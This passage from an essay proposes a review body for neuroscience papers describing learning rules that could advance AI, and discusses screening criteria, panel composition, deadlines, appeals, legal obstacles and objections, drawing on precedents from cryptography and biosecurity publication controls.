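A body that tried to review every neuroscience paper would be overwhelmed by false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuroscientists write 40,000 papers a year and ten of them contain something dangerous. Reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, which is about 800 papers. Only about one flagged paper in ninety would then be dangerous. If the body reviewed only papers with a learning rule that already works in an artificial network, there might be 400, including all ten dangerous ones. The same reviewers would catch nine and wrongly flag about eight, so more than half of the flagged papers would be dangerous. A narrow criterion for review therefore helps more than skilled reviewers do, provided that authors apply it honestly.

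Review should also be triggered early. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that Stanford University required researchers seeking certain grants for AI projects to describe the risks of their work to society, and released the money only once a panel was satisfied. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who responded to a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. A funder of cortical research could do the same, and also require researchers to tell the review body if they find an unexpected learning rule later in the project.

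The panel would need computational neuroscientists, engineers who have trained large models, an alignment researcher, a doctor and a few lay people. Most of the engineers would come from AI companies or hope to return to one. The panel could require them to give up any financial interest and stay off related projects for a year or two, but this would deter some of the best candidates. Discussion alone may not settle much, as NSABB's split vote suggests, so one engineer should try the rule on an independent problem before the panel meets. If the engineer can't make it work in two weeks, the paper can probably be published.

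A review can share too little information or too much. The cryptography group knew too little to say whether secrecy was justified, while the Merkle paper became public because a reader who opposed the restriction had a full copy. As with an author's own advisers, most panel members could see only a description, and the few who saw the equation would first promise to accept the decision. The panel should publish how many papers it reviews and how many it asks authors to withhold, but not their subjects.

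Sixty days is a reasonable deadline for a review. The US National Science Foundation used it in a 1980 cryptography grant to Adleman, who had to hold back potentially classifiable results while officials reviewed them, but only if they finished within that time. A review body could adopt the same rule so that a slow review never blocks a paper. Any request to withhold should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the body gives new reasons.

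Authors would also need a way to appeal. The cryptography panel was a fair attempt, since the NSA chose only two of its five members, but the government chose the other three. For neuroscience, a learned society could appoint most of the appeal panel. The panel should be able to compensate the people who lose most, as Szilard wanted. A doctoral student whose paper is held back could receive an extra year's funding and a dated certificate, signed by the panel, that employers could consider.

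Giving a review body the power to block publication is harder than setting up its procedures. An American body with that power would face the First Amendment objection that the Justice Department raised in 1978, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code. A federal funder that restricted unclassified results would go against NSDD-189. Private funders don't have this problem, so a foundation that pays for cortical research could write the review into its contracts next year.

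A national body would have no authority over laboratories abroad, and governments may disagree even about a single paper. In 2012 the US government had dropped its objection to Fouchier's paper while the Dutch government was still holding it. Journals and preprint servers have a wider reach than any government. bioRxiv already screens submissions for material that might pose a biosecurity risk, so it has staff who could refer a paper describing an unusual learning rule to a panel. A body could also ask foreign laboratories for the kind of promise Szilard wanted from Joliot, but it would do better to have someone eminent ask. Weart thinks Joliot's group might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written.

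### The case against a review body

Many scientists would oppose any such review, and there is some precedent for their position. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a 1982 review that concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and ultimately weaken American security by weakening American technology. Neuroscience could suffer similarly if young researchers avoided work on learning rules.

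Davida had reason to fear that voluntary review would become compulsory. Pierce reports that the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982, officials used the export rules to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego. Cryptographers ultimately avoided compulsory review, partly because they resisted and partly because their work was so useful to business. A body with a narrow remit and a fixed expiry date would be less likely to grow, but its founders could not promise what a later government would do with it.

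A government reviewer might also want to use the algorithms it reviews. The NSA judged other people's codes while being the country's largest user of codes. An official body for brain algorithms would be among the first to see every promising one, at a time when governments are competing over AI. If it passed them to a military laboratory, researchers who had withheld their work from the public would end up helping an arms race. This is a good reason to put such a body under a learned society or a foundation, even though it would have less power there.

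The most damaging objection to a review body is that it would slow down only people who publish. Flourish would never have to send it a manuscript. A body that covered only universities could be worse than none, because it could help secretive companies pull ahead. It would be worth having only if companies had to notify it of comparable discoveries before using them in a product. Neither the accord nor the state laws require this of a company like Flourish, and its investors would resist such a requirement.

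Critics can also say that nobody has the skill to review such results. A funder could test this before anyone spends much money by giving a trial panel fifty old neuroscience papers, including a few obscure ones that AI developers later used, with the authors' names and the dates removed. The members would have a month to judge which papers mattered and estimate how soon someone else would have reached the same result. If they did no better than chance, the funder could drop the idea without having delayed any publication.
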